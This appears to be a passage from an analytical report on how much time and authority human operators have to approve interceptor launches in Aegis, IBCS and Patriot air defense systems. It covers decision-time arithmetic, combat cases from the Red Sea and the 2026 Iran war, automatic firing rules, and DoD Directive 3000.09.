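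The Aegis screens have been unreliable. DOT&E reported in March 2026 that testing "continues to demonstrate hardware reliability and software stability concerns" with the Aegis Display System and the ships' older main radar. It judged one recent software variant "not currently operationally suitable" because of low reliability and availability, so sailors cannot count on it to work when they need it. The details are classified, as is DOT&E's assessment of the variant's combat performance. Testing of this generation of Aegis software should end in fiscal 2027. A frozen or missing display may be worse for approval than a poor recommendation, because the crew can no longer check anything.

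### IBCS and the best weapon

Soldiers operate IBCS from an engagement operations center, a shelter that fits on the back of a truck. There, according to DOT&E, they "monitor and direct" the use of radars and the engagement of air threats. Their screens run what Williams calls the Common Warfighter Machine Interface, which gives units at every level the same air picture. No public picture or description of the approval step is nearly as detailed as those of the old Patriot console.

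The Army's slogan for the system is "any sensor, best weapon". The weapons it can recommend include jammers and other non-destructive means. Williams adds that this saves advanced interceptors for the hardest targets. The choice of "best" weapon therefore involves a judgment about stocks as well as the chance of a kill, and a soldier who accepts the recommendation is accepting both.

A soldier at an IBCS screen may approve a launch from another unit's launcher against a track from a third unit's radar. A Patriot lieutenant knows the battery's own launchers and can sometimes spot an odd recommendation. An IBCS operator has many more combinations to compare and knows less about each, so IBCS operators probably accept the recommended pairing by default more often than Patriot operators do. This is an inference from the design, as neither the Army nor the testers have published data on what operators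 check or change.

The best public clue to who approves engagements in IBCS comes from an early user test in 2016. DOT&E found that soldiers could not coordinate effectively with "engagement and identification authorities", which it described as a key function in air defense. So the design assumed that people outside the operators' shelter would hold the authority to identify and engage at least some targets. DOT&E blamed immature software and the system's limited ability to work across several levels of command. A lack of training on the new equipment also limited what the operators could try.

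The 2016 version also broke down often. DOT&E reported an average of 6 to 8 hours between failures that halted the system, while the Army had set 31 hours as the condition for starting the test. Breaking Defense (2017) quoted an official assessment that the system had a 6% chance of running for 72 hours without such a failure, when the requirement was 90%. The engagement operations center ran for up to 16 hours on average before a failure made it ineffective, and the minimum requirement was 446 hours.

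(The first two figures do not quite agree. If failures come at a constant rate, a 6% chance of lasting 72 hours implies an average of about 26 hours between them, while an average of 8 hours would make the chance about 1 in 8,000. The two probably rest on different periods or different ways of counting failures.)

These numbers are ten years old and are weak evidence about the system that soldiers use now. The Army ran a much larger test between August 2021 and October 2022, with three missile flights. DOT&E's fiscal 2023 entry, *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*, says the evaluation covered whether soldiers got the information they needed to identify and engage threats, how well they could operate the system, and whether their training was adequate. These findings would help in judging operator approval, but they are classified. The Army won permission for full-rate production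 in April 2023. A year later, DOT&E's fiscal 2024 entry of the same title still recommended that the Army finish correcting the deficiencies and demonstrate the corrections.

Problems with the simulation tools delayed a follow-on test until June 2025. Some of those problems persisted, so the Army had to repeat part of the test, and DOT&E expected to finish its assessment no earlier than early 2026. That report will also be classified. Its results matter for operator approval because the simulated raids present operators with many threats at once, which a live flight test with two targets cannot do.

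GAO concluded in *Army Modernization* (2025) that the Army's efforts to develop air and missile defenses would benefit from applying leading practices. The most relevant public remark on workload is DOT&E's general statement in 2026 that surveys are often the only way to measure the workload, fatigue and frustration of people who use military systems. DOT&E's public entries on IBCS and Aegis contain no such measurements.

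### Does the network fire by itself?

Some trade coverage gives the impression that nobody approves an IBCS shot. Army Recognition's *Inside How U.S. Army's New Integrated Battle Command System Counters Air* (2025) describes algorithms that choose the launcher or interceptor, after which the network "executes the engagement automatically". The article covers a flight test on October 2, 2025, in which IBCS guided the interception of two maneuvering cruise missile targets at White Sands, New Mexico.

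Pierce (2025) reports in the Army's own account, *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System*, that soldiers from an air defense battalion used the system in the test. DOT&E also describes soldiers directing engagements. Williams, discussing prototype links to offensive weapons, allows for engagements with or without a human decision.

These accounts are all compatible if "automatically" refers to what happens after the order. Patriot's launch sequence is automatic in that sense, and a network has more steps to automate after the order, such as passing radar data between units that previously could not share it. "Automatically" probably has this meaning, but the public record does not confirm it. None of these sources specifies whether a soldier consented to each of the two shots in October 2025, or which engagement modes the fielded software offers.

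Army Recognition is also a questionable source on a related point. It reported in October that the follow-on testing was complete, but according to DOT&E's report the following March, part of the testing was still unfinished. Pierce had called the flight the "culmination" of the test, which may explain the confusion.

### The argument from a shared air picture

Much of the case for IBCS is that a shared air picture would prevent attacks on friendly aircraft. Laird makes this argument in *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense*, citing the loss of three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait in March 2026, during the war with Iran. In his account, Kuwaiti operators with a cluttered radar picture mistook the fighters for incoming Iranian threats and fired. He does not blame the operators. He writes that they followed their procedures, but that the procedures depended on a common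 air picture that did not exist.

The general argument is sound but limited. If each country sees only what its own radars detect, one defender may know that an aircraft is friendly while another does not. A shared track would give both the friendly label. Laird adds that separate pictures waste interceptors because two batteries can fire at the same missile. He gives no figure for how often this happened in the war.

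The Kuwait case is a poor example, however, because a ground battery probably did not fire the missiles. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), the first official statement, blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" without naming a weapon. In later press reports summarized by Air Data News, people briefed on the early findings said a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter may have shot down all three jets with three missiles. Kuwaiti F/A-18s were flying that morning to defend against drones.

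The physical evidence supports the same conclusion. Video appears to show an F-15E falling with its rear in flames and both tail fins gone, damage consistent with a short-range heat-seeking missile fired from behind. All six crew members survived, which some observers thought less likely after a hit from a larger ground-launched missile. Valduga (2026) reported in September, in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, that experts who studied the images had traced the damage on at least one jet to a missile from an F/A-18.

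None of this is official. Binnie (2026) called the claim about the single fighter "uncorroborated" in *Iran conflict 2026*, a report on an Iranian television interview broadcast that June. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists the three jets as lost to friendly fire. In September, Valduga wrote that public information still did not fully explain the mistaken identification.

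If a fighter pilot did fire, the case has almost nothing to do with how software pairs ground launchers with tracks, because the pilot could choose only from the weapons on one aircraft. A shared air picture might still have helped, for instance if the pilot's display had marked the F-15Es as friendly or a ground controller had told the pilot they were. There is no public account of what the pilot saw, whether the IFF equipment worked, or whether a controller ordered the attack.

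The Iranian pilots in that interview claimed they caused the confusion by flying two F-5 fighters into Kuwait below 50 feet to bomb a US Army camp, after which a Kuwaiti jet shot at the wrong aircraft. They have an obvious motive to say so. If the story is true, the defenders were right that enemy jets were nearby, but a network might not have shown them where, because ground radars have difficulty detecting aircraft that low. The network would mainly have helped by identifying the F-15Es as friendly.

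Sharing tracks is also hard to do well, even within one navy. In March 2025, the cruiser USS *Chosin* practiced tracking with the destroyer USS *Mustin* over a network that lets ships combine their radar data. DOT&E reported that the exercises revealed performance problems in both Aegis and the network.

Such mistakes also happen between forces of the same country. On December 4, 2026, a US F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to a CENTCOM statement quoted in CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The investigation is preliminary, and it is not publicly known whether the two aircraft were sharing tracks.

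## How much time an approval gets

The time for an approval begins when a track is firm enough to judge and ends at the last moment when an interceptor launch can still succeed. It is usually much shorter than the incoming missile's flight, because the radar may detect the missile late and the interceptor needs time to reach it.

### The time budget

Suppose a missile flies at a constant speed v straight toward a launcher, and the radar first detects it at a distance R. The software takes T seconds to build a track that a person can judge. The interceptor averages a speed u and has to hit the missile at least a distance d away, to keep the debris off the base. The time left for a decision is then

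W = (R − d) / v − d / u − T

The first term is the time the missile takes to fly from R to d, and the second is the time the interceptor takes to reach d.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the missile flies at 1.5 km per second and the radar detects it 150 km away. Tracking takes 15 seconds, the interceptor averages 1 km per second, and the hit has to happen at least 15 km away. The missile reaches that point in 90 seconds. Tracking and the interceptor's flight take 15 seconds each, which leaves 60 seconds for the decision.

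| Case (all numbers invented) | Time for the decision |
|---|---|
| Missile at 1.5 km/s, detected at 150 km | 60 s |
| The same, but at 3 km/s | 15 s |
| The same, but detected at 75 km | 10 s |
| The same, with time for a second shot after a miss | 10 s |
| Drone at 0.05 km/s, detected at 30 km | 270 s |

Doubling the missile's speed cuts the decision time by three quarters, because tracking and the interceptor's flight still take 30 seconds. The drone leaves the most time to decide, even though it flies too low for the radar to detect it beyond 30 km.

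Allowing for a second shot leaves less time for approval because the first interceptor has to meet the missile much farther out. In the example, the second interceptor must launch 75 seconds after detection. If the crew needs five seconds to see whether the first one hit, the first must reach the missile by second 70, when the missile is still 45 km away. That flight takes 45 seconds, so the first interceptor must launch by second 25. Tracking takes 15 of those 25 seconds, which leaves at most 10 for approval.

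A crew that takes longer than 10 seconds can still fire, but it no longer has time to see the result and fire again. To get the same chance of a kill, it has to launch two interceptors together, so slow reviews use up scarce missiles. Navy crews typically fire at least two interceptors at each threat anyway, according to The War Zone's *Navy Has Fired Around 100 Standard Series Missiles At Houthi Drones, Missiles*.

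The recommended pairing can also expire while the operator reviews it. Each launcher has its own deadline to fire, which comes sooner for badly placed launchers. If the operator hesitates, the software may by then recommend a different launcher, or none.

### Twenty tracks and one reviewer

For example, a reviewer who has a 60-second window and needs 8 seconds per track can finish seven decisions. If 20 tracks appear at once, 13 go unreviewed. The system does not fire at those 13 in semi-automatic mode, but it fires at all of them in automatic mode. To review all 20, the reviewer would have 3 seconds for each.

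Suppose that one of the 20 tracks is a friendly aircraft that the software has labeled hostile, and that the reviewer takes the tracks in random order. The reviewer has a 35% chance of reaching the aircraft in time. In automatic mode, the system therefore has a 65% chance of firing at it before the reviewer has checked it. In semi-automatic mode, the system would not fire at the aircraft if it went unreviewed, but it also would not fire at the twelve other unreviewed tracks, all of which are hostile.

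The best order for reviewing tracks depends on the mode. In semi-automatic mode, the reviewer should start with the most dangerous tracks, because the system won't engage them without approval. In automatic mode, the reviewer should start with the tracks most likely to be friendly, since the system will engage the others by itself. A queue that ranks tracks by urgency therefore suits only semi-automatic mode.

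The spacing of tracks matters as much as their number. If the same 20 tracks appeared five seconds apart, each with its own 60-second window, the reviewer could finish 19 of them. If they appeared eight seconds apart, the reviewer could, in theory, keep up indefinitely. An attacker who wants to defeat the review therefore has good reason to make all the tracks appear at once.

### Reported times in the Red Sea

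The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, began firing at ships in the Red Sea in late 2023. US Navy officers' public accounts of these attacks give the best available decision times, but it is often unclear whether a figure is the time a crew had or the time it used.

Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, then deputy head of US forces in the Middle East, said a destroyer's captain has "about nine to 15 seconds" to decide whether to shoot when a ballistic missile is coming at the ship at about 3,000 miles per hour. The missile travels 7.5 to 12.5 miles in that time.

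Commander Jeremy Robertson, who captained the destroyer USS *Carney*, gave the nearest thing to a figure for time used. He said the process takes "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). In that time the crew had to confirm that the missile was inbound and within reach of the ship's weapons, and that nobody was out on deck. If both officers are right, crews used nearly all the time they had, leaving little for doubts. But Robertson may have meant the time available rather than the time used, and the Navy has not published logs that would settle the question.

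Crews often have only seconds to decide both whether to engage and which weapon to use, according to CBS News' *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission*.

Slower threats leave more time. "We could have seconds, or we could have minutes," an officer in the combat information center of the destroyer USS *Gravely* told Bertrand, in *Inside the US Navy’s frontline fight against the Houthis*. But even a cruise missile can get close enough to leave the crew little time to stop it. In January 2024 one came within a mile of the *Gravely* before the ship shot it down with its Phalanx gun, a last-ditch defense. A missile flying at 600 miles per hour covers a mile in six seconds.

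Drones leave the reviewer more time than missiles do, but they also take longer to review because they are harder to identify. In *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025), an active-duty officer says that a missile from Yemen is easy to recognize by its origin and speed, while drones "just act like airplanes". A former destroyer commander describes the check as "hook and look", in which the officer selects an unknown track, works out what it is, and verifies it again in case the radar or a sailor has swapped its label with that of a nearby jet. The commander calls this hard with a couple of aircraft, really hard with 15, and "very, very hard" with 15 aircraft plus missiles and drones. A fixed 8 seconds per review is therefore probably optimistic, since the time per track seems to rise with the number of tracks.

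Real raids have involved about 20 objects, but defenders did not have to judge them all in one minute. On October 19, 2023, the *Carney* shot down 15 drones and four cruise missiles in a 10-hour fight, according to the U.S. Navy. That is an average of about one every half hour, though they may not have come evenly. On January 9, 2024, defenders shot down 18 drones, two cruise missiles and a ballistic missile launched by the Houthis, The Christian Science Monitor reported. Several ships and carrier jets shared the work.

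Pilots who defended Israel against Iranian drones in April 2024 had more time. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Drones and Mass Salvo Attacks*, which draws on interviews with US personnel, describes about 20 targets on a pilot's radar display at the start. Because the drones flew low and about as fast as a car, crews had to rule out cars by checking a moving map for roads and then looking for headlights through an infrared or optical sensor. The jets used up their missiles within 20 minutes. An F-15E carried eight, so its crew had at most two and a half minutes per missile on average, including identification. Crews could also let some drones pass, then turn around, catch up and identify them again, which a Patriot crew cannot do with a ballistic missile.

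### Al Udeid and the 2026 Iran war

In June 2025 Iran fired ballistic missiles at Al Udeid, a US air base in Qatar. About 44 American soldiers with two Patriot batteries defended it alongside Qatari Patriot crews. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked reporters to imagine being the lieutenant in charge in the control station, aged 25 or 26, with "approximately two minutes, 120 seconds to either succeed or fail". He also said the soldiers had "only seconds" for complex decisions (Altman, 2025, *Largest Patriot Missile Salvo In U.S. Military History*).

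The 120 seconds available seem to cover the whole defense, including the interceptors' flight. President Trump said Iran had warned that it would fire 14 missiles. One person judging them one at a time would have had less than 9 seconds for each, even if interceptors took no time to fly. The actual crews shared the work, and Caine gave no figure for a single decision.

Identification at Al Udeid was also unusually easy. The US had warning of an attack that morning, most aircraft had left the base days earlier, and the crews had orders to point their launchers north. With few friendly aircraft nearby, a reviewer had far fewer possible errors to catch than at a busy base. One missile still hit the base, according to a later Pentagon disclosure reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iranian Ballistic Missile Hit US Air Base in Qatar in June*.

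The 2026 war brought far larger raids. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran’s Drone Campaign in the Gulf* counts 867 drones and 339 missiles on March 1, and between 190 and 392 drones and missiles a day over the following week. Spread evenly over 24 hours, the March 1 total would average one drone or missile every 72 seconds across the whole Gulf. But Iran sent its drones in large waves, and the daily total doesn't show how many drones and missiles any one crew faced in its busiest minute.

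By its own published count, the 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command, the headquarters responsible for the US Army's air and missile defense in the region, successfully engaged 125 ballistic missiles in the 12-day war of June 2025 and neutralized over 1,200 ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and drones in the 2026 war. Lieutenant General John Rafferty, who heads the Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, gave the figures, which The War Zone reported in August 2026.

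These figures count successes across a whole command over months. They leave out threats that got through and threats that allied forces destroyed, and they combine slow drones with ballistic missiles. They show that Army crews had to make, or let the software make, a great many engagement decisions, but they don't measure how long each decision took.

### One minute in a day

Operators spend most of their time with nothing to approve. In 2004, after Patriot crews had shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center at Fort Bliss, sent an email asking how to establish vigilance at the proper time. He described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

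Hawley, whose laboratory received the email, interprets the panic as the crew's scramble to get back into the loop. Operators who have been watching a quiet screen have to work out what is going on before they can judge any particular track. They notice an abnormal situation later than people who have been controlling the system by hand, and they take longer to act. In the invented raid, if the reviewer spent 20 seconds working out the situation, 40 would remain for reviews, enough to finish five tracks instead of seven.

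The *Carney*'s fight in October 2023 began much this way. The day was routine until about 4 p.m., when an announcement ordered everyone off the outer decks. A radar technician recalled wondering what the order meant, having never heard it before. The crew later fell into a rhythm, but the days stayed unpredictable, and some passed with no launches.

Staying alert for long periods causes its own problems. The active-duty officer who compared drones to airplanes also told Ziezulewicz that ships run a "high-stress scenario" the whole time they are in the Red Sea, which can be months. False alarms are frequent. Bertrand describes alarms on an aircraft carrier at 4 a.m. for a drone that turned out to be no threat. Radar clutter, partly from sand in the air, can look like an object approaching the ship at 780 knots and then vanish. The former destroyer commander warned that sailors who routinely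 delete such tracks "could end up dropping a missile". Even an alert operator can therefore miss a real threat after seeing many similar false tracks.

The senior warrant officer of the 32nd, Noel Del Real, gave a more confident account to Aviation Week in 2026. He said that once soldiers accept that they are the enemy's top target, they go into a "high-vigilance, high-focus mode". That may well be true during heavy attacks, but it is a leader's description of soldiers, not a measurement of how long their focus lasts. Some attacks were also light. On June 2, 2026, Iran fired three missiles at Bahrain, all of them intercepted, and two at Kuwait, which fell short or broke up, according to CENTCOM's *U.S., Partner Forces Defend Against Aggressive Iranian Behavior* (2026).

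Frequent simulator sessions are the usual remedy for skills that fade on quiet watches, but Hawley points out that the extreme situations that need a skilled person are hard to simulate. A warning like the one the crews at Al Udeid received may improve vigilance more, because operators then know when to be alert.

### Ways to gain time

Earlier detection adds time without shortening the review. In the invented raid, doubling the detection range from 150 to 300 km would raise the window from 60 to 160 seconds, exactly enough for one person to review all 20 tracks. But distant tracks are usually less accurate, so the reviewer may have to approve before the predicted impact point has settled, or wait and lose some of the added time.

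Long-range radars are attractive targets, so the extra time they provide can disappear during a war. By late March 2026 Iran appeared to have destroyed a long-range US radar in Jordan and damaged another in Qatar, according to The War Zone's *Retired Patriot Battalion Commander On The Challenges Of Defeating Iran’s Barrages*. David Shank, the retired commander, explained that one Patriot battery's radar can stand in for another's if the two are close enough. This keeps the launchers useful, but a Patriot radar would not restore the warning time lost with a longer-range one.

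More reviewers would also help. Three people taking 8 seconds per review could finish 21 reviews in a minute, enough for the whole raid. But they would have to split the tracks among themselves, so only one person would review each track. In a Patriot shelter, where two people now work on the same engagement, splitting the queue would remove what little cross-checking there is. Someone would also have to make sure that two reviewers don't give the same track different labels. Ships in a group already have this problem. The former destroyer commander said that a label entered on the shared data link can override another ship's objections.

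A larger crew doesn't necessarily mean more reviewers. A destroyer has 10 to 20 people on watch in its combat information center, but many of them are looking for submarines, following surface ships or handling communications, and the decision to fire still goes through one or two officers. New reviewers also need training. The same commander said it takes "a miracle" to keep one team together from basic training through deployment.

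Delegating engagement authority saves the time it takes to ask higher headquarters for permission. If a request took 30 seconds of the hypothetical window, the reviewer would have time for only three tracks. After the second shootdown of a friendly aircraft in 2003, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defense. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a request to be practical, and that the decision in effect "took Patriot out of the fight".

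The headquarters may know things that the battery does not, such as which flights are returning late, and delegation removes the chance to check a target against that information. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 was acting within its right to self-defense. A sensible compromise is to delegate authority for ballistic missiles and keep it higher up for aircraft, where there is usually more time and more need for outside information. Shank's 2026 description of the general process still includes a decision maker who directs a lower unit to engage a specific target.

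With grouped approvals, an operator accepts several engagements at once. If the software sorted the 20 tracks into four groups of five and the operator spent 12 seconds on each group, the whole raid would take 48 seconds, or 2.4 seconds per track. That is less than the 3 seconds that seemed too short before. The operator saves time only by not looking at the tracks one by one. This is reasonable for five missiles that rose from the same area within a minute and are all on ballistic paths, because the evidence for one supports the others. It is much riskier for five slow tracks, one of which may be a helicopter, because the operator would have to look for the odd one out and a group symbol could hide it.

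Rules set in advance save the most time, because people do the thinking before the raid. Suppose 14 of the 20 tracks are ballistic missiles and the crew has set the system to engage those automatically, where its orders permit. The other six then take 48 seconds to review. The people who write such a rule can spend weeks on it and test it in simulation. But they are judging a category, not each track, so if the software mistakes an aircraft for a ballistic missile, the aircraft gets no review unless someone notices in time to intervene. Hawley accepts that the details of a ballistic missile engagement are too complex and too fast for direct human control.

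Other rules shorten the queue by preventing some shots. Shank said that US air defenders let a missile land if it is heading for uninhabited desert. That decision depends on the predicted impact point. A small base at Al Tanf in Syria had a stricter rule. Its anti-drone missile system, Coyote, would not work if it picked up a friendly aircraft's transponder nearby, so fighters had to stay more than 10 miles away. This protects friendly aircraft without using any of the operator's time, as long as their transponders work. But a fighter that strays too close can disable the system during an attack.

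## Automatic modes and the rules for switching them on

Patriot and Aegis can both fire automatically under rules that people set before a raid, so the crew's only role is to stop shots it disagrees with. Patriot's automatic mode is close to a single switch, while Aegis has separate rules that a crew can turn on one at a time.

### Patriot and Safeguard

An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the logic of its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a defense against nuclear missiles that the US deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once a person gave Safeguard permission to start, its computer ran the battle. That was reasonable for a system meant to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where friendly aircraft don't fly and a mistaken shot would have mattered little compared with a warhead that got through. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly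 and civilian aircraft, so its software has many more chances to misidentify an object.

Before the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, some in the service wanted automatic to be its normal mode. But the first guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode at all, consistent with early studies of how it handled ordinary aircraft. The mode stayed in the software because it was available from Safeguard and because a large Cold War attack might have justified it.

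Crews first used automatic mode in combat in 1991, against the Scud ballistic missiles that Iraq fired during the Gulf War. Hawley thought semi-automatic mode was too slow to counter them. Stories later circulated of close calls in which the system mislabeled friendly aircraft, but none ended in a shootdown.

The Army took the war as proof that the mode worked, though the evidence was thin. Analysts have argued ever since about how many Scuds Patriot destroyed, the war lasted only six weeks, and the close calls are known only from anecdotes. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on what researchers had learned about people and automation, and urged the Army's system and training developers to be careful with automatic mode, but by his own account he did not persuade them.

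The guidance had reversed by 2002, when an official Army document cited by Kahn and colleagues made automatic engagement the default on the grounds that an operator has very little time once the system has classified a target as a ballistic missile. This reasoning had some merit, but a default chosen for ballistic missiles can still be on when many aircraft are in the area.

Hawley's main criticism is that the mode is "mostly an all-or-none operating mode". It has few of what he calls decision leverage points, where operators can influence the engagement logic as it runs. One such point might be a setting that lets the system fire at tracks on which two radars agree and holds the rest for a person. Hawley also describes Patriot batteries in 2003 that were in an automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so crews could apparently limit the automation to one kind of target, but they had little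 to adjust within that class. Commanders who wanted a second look at each target in 2003 resorted to holding their launchers on standby.

### Aegis doctrine statements

A doctrine statement is a preset if-then rule that determines how Aegis treats tracks that meet certain conditions. Different statements cover different steps, so a crew can automate some steps and do the rest manually. The table is based on the settings that Kahn and colleagues list.

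| Setting | What Aegis does | What the crew still does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Shows the track and the evidence | Labels the track, decides whether to fire |
| IFF doctrine | Sends IFF queries to tracks in a set area | Judges what the reply means |
| Identification doctrine | Labels tracks by location, speed, course and IFF reply | Checks the label, decides whether to fire |
| Drop-Track doctrine | Removes tracks that look false, such as weather clutter | Notices if a real object has vanished |
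| Auto SM | Picks out threatening tracks and alerts the crew | Orders each shot |
| Auto-Special | Fires at tracks that meet preset conditions | Stops a shot it disagrees with |

The names are a little misleading, because under Auto SM a person still has to fire the Standard Missile (SM), the ship's main interceptor. Only Auto-Special corresponds to Patriot's automatic mode.

How much human judgment remains under Auto-Special depends on which other statements are active. If Aegis also labels the tracks, a track can go from first contact to launch without anyone touching a console. If sailors label the tracks by hand and the firing rule applies only to hostile ones, the sailor who enters "hostile" has in effect ordered the shot. That sailor may think of the entry as record-keeping that someone more senior will review.

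Here is an invented example of a firing rule:

*If a track is less than 40 km away, is approaching at more than 600 meters per second, will pass within 2 km of the ship and has not answered an IFF query, then fire two interceptors at it.*

A missile that crosses the 40 km line at 600 meters per second is 67 seconds from the ship. Aegis would launch near the start of that time, so a sailor who wants to prevent the launch has to act before the track reaches the line.

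The rule is fairly safe for airliners, which cruise at about 250 meters per second, but it would ignore many anti-ship cruise missiles, which are not much faster. Lowering the threshold to 200 meters per second would catch the cruise missiles, but also airliners and most fighter jets. Adding a condition that the track must be below 100 meters would exclude the airliners again, but not a friendly jet flying low with a broken transponder, and it would miss any missile that dives from high altitude. Each added condition removes some mistakes and creates others, and whoever writes the rule has to guess in advance which will matter.

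The Navy does not publish its doctrine statements or its rules for who may activate them. Since the captain answers for the ship's weapons, a statement that lets the ship fire by itself would normally need the captain's approval, and officers in the combat information center would switch it on and off. They can stop the firing by halting a single engagement or deactivating the statement. The method least prone to error is the ship's keyed switch, which blocks all missile launches.

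Lockheed Martin's Rich Calabrese calls this kind of control, in which the system acts unless a person vetoes it, "command by negation". In The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy's Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat*, an interview from about 2021, he says that Aegis could in theory have run by itself from the start, and that crews choose how much it does on its own. Newer software can show an operator the probabilities or reasons behind its choices, but Calabrese says "there's really no time for the operator to be in the loop". If he is right, few operators will be able to read the reasons before the launch. His company sells the automation, so he has an interest in presenting it as unavoidable, but the decision times that Navy captains reported from the Red Sea are consistent with that view.

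### Approving a class of engagements

When a captain activates a firing rule, the captain approves every engagement it will produce, before any of the targets has appeared. For a whole class of tracks, the captain has already decided what counts as hostile and whether to attack it. The software makes the third judgment in an approval, which weapon to use. Calabrese describes the pairing logic as comparing options such as using a long-range missile early or waiting to use something else.

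The case for deciding this way rests mainly on saturation attacks, such as the invented raid in which one reviewer had time for only seven of 20 tracks. Hawley, who is no enthusiast for automation, also warns about operators who trust the software too little and don't let it act as freely as a large raid requires. Their interference, like a slow review, can let missiles through.

Another advantage of a written rule is that other people can examine it. A lawyer can read it and a test team can run it against recorded air traffic, but they cannot do either with a lieutenant's judgment in the last ten seconds. If something goes wrong, investigators can see exactly what the commander approved.

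The case against automatic modes is that their rules still apply in situations the rules' author did not foresee. Hawley calls Patriot's engagement logic "brittle" for this reason. A person who notices that a situation is odd may hold fire, but an automatic mode will do so only if someone has written that response into its rules.

An automatic rule with a very low error rate can still be quite dangerous when nearly everything in the air is friendly, and the traffic can change while the rule stays the same. Brookings, citing the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, reports that in the first 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war there were nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter and 41,000 sorties by friendly aircraft. Suppose that a rule wrongly matches one sortie in 10,000, that the batteries detect every sortie, and that crews catch none of the errors. The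 first two assumptions are invented and the third is pessimistic, but together they imply that the rule would fire at about four friendly aircraft in the month, compared with nine real attacks.

By the same arithmetic, a crew that switched the rule on only during large raids would keep most of the rule's benefit and avoid most of the risk. That month averaged about 1,370 sorties a day, so with the rule always on, the system would fire at a friendly aircraft roughly once a week. Almost all of the benefit comes in the few minutes of a large raid, because an alert crew may be able to handle a lone missile in semi-automatic mode.

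That works only if the crew has warning of an attack. A crew that is slow to notice the first ballistic missile in semi-automatic mode lets it through, which is presumably why the 2002 guidance left automatic mode on. Someone also has to switch the rule off afterwards, and a crew tired from an attack may forget. Giving each rule an expiry time would help. On the whole, the case for leaving an automatic mode on is fairly strong for ballistic missiles, whose trajectories are distinctive, and weak for anything that flies like an aircraft.

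Designers can also misjudge how crews will use a system. In 1991, a Patriot computer tracked incoming missiles less precisely after running continuously for long periods. Ding (2024) writes that specialists knew about the fault and had a software patch, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. The error was in tracking, not in a firing rule, and it led to a failed defense. But firing rules also depend on track data, and the author of such a rule would have had no reason to add a condition about how long the computer had been running.

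Attackers who learn that a ship automatically fires at everything above a certain speed can keep their missiles below that speed, or send cheap decoys above it until the ship runs short of interceptors. A crew that approves each shot may notice the pattern after the third or fourth decoy.

### How the Army and the Navy governed automation

Kahn and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared Patriot and Aegis because the two systems automate much the same steps. They conclude that the Army organized itself around trusting the system, while the Navy organized itself around trusting the sailors.

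For the Army, they cite the 2002 default and the training, which critics said consisted of "rote drills" and gave crews little practice in judgment. After the success claimed for Patriot in 1991, operators learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Hawley adds that the Army reduced both the training and the experience level of its crews after that war, apparently believing that more automation requires less expertise. He thinks it requires more, because operators must understand how the software reaches its results in order to overrule it.

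The evidence indicates that several qualified Navy sailors help identify a track, and that they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. According to a 1991 training manual, the IFF equipment might be faulty, so sailors who got no reply were to send as many aircraft as possible to look at the contact.

The contrast is probably real, but the evidence for it is uneven. The study compares Army guidance from 2002 with a Navy training manual from 1991, and neither shows what crews did on an ordinary watch. The Navy manual also says that if time is short and no correct IFF reply comes, the crew must assume that the contact is an enemy, so distrust of the equipment does little to protect a friendly aircraft in that situation.

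Some of the difference between the Army's and the Navy's habits may come from their systems and missions rather than from policy. A ship's combat information center has far more people than a Patriot shelter, so the Navy can have several of them look at one track. The Army defends fixed places against ballistic missiles with a handful of soldiers.

Hawley gives some reason to think that culture matters independently. He compares Patriot units with "high-reliability organizations", which run dangerous and unpredictable operations with few accidents because their members stay constantly wary. Two of his three examples, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks, are naval. In 2017 he judged that Patriot units were not high-reliability organizations.

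After the shootdowns of 2003, the Army moved toward the Navy's approach. It accepted that the system could be wrong, added checks on engagement decisions, and taught trainees to question the software's labels. But as of 2017 it had not lengthened the training much, and soldiers still left their posts before becoming fully proficient. Hawley reports that similar mistakes continued in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the test script. There is little public evidence on whether this has improved since then.

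### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on automatic firing is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Its central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. A captain who studies a firing rule, activates it and watches what happens could meet this requirement.

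Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if the operator can override it. Patriot and Aegis therefore count as autonomous in their automatic modes. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

The definition of a "specific target group" separates approving particular engagements from approving a class of them. A particular formation of enemy aircraft is a specific group, but a general type of target is not. An operator who presses one button to approve engagements against five missiles shown on the screen is therefore still using a semi-autonomous weapon, while a captain who activates a rule against all fast, approaching missiles is using an autonomous one.

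Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding. Air and missile defense largely escapes this review, because the directive exempts weapons that meet all of these conditions:

- An operator supervises the weapon and can stop an engagement.
- The weapon selects and attacks materiel, which means equipment and not people.
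- It is for local defense against time-critical or saturation attacks.
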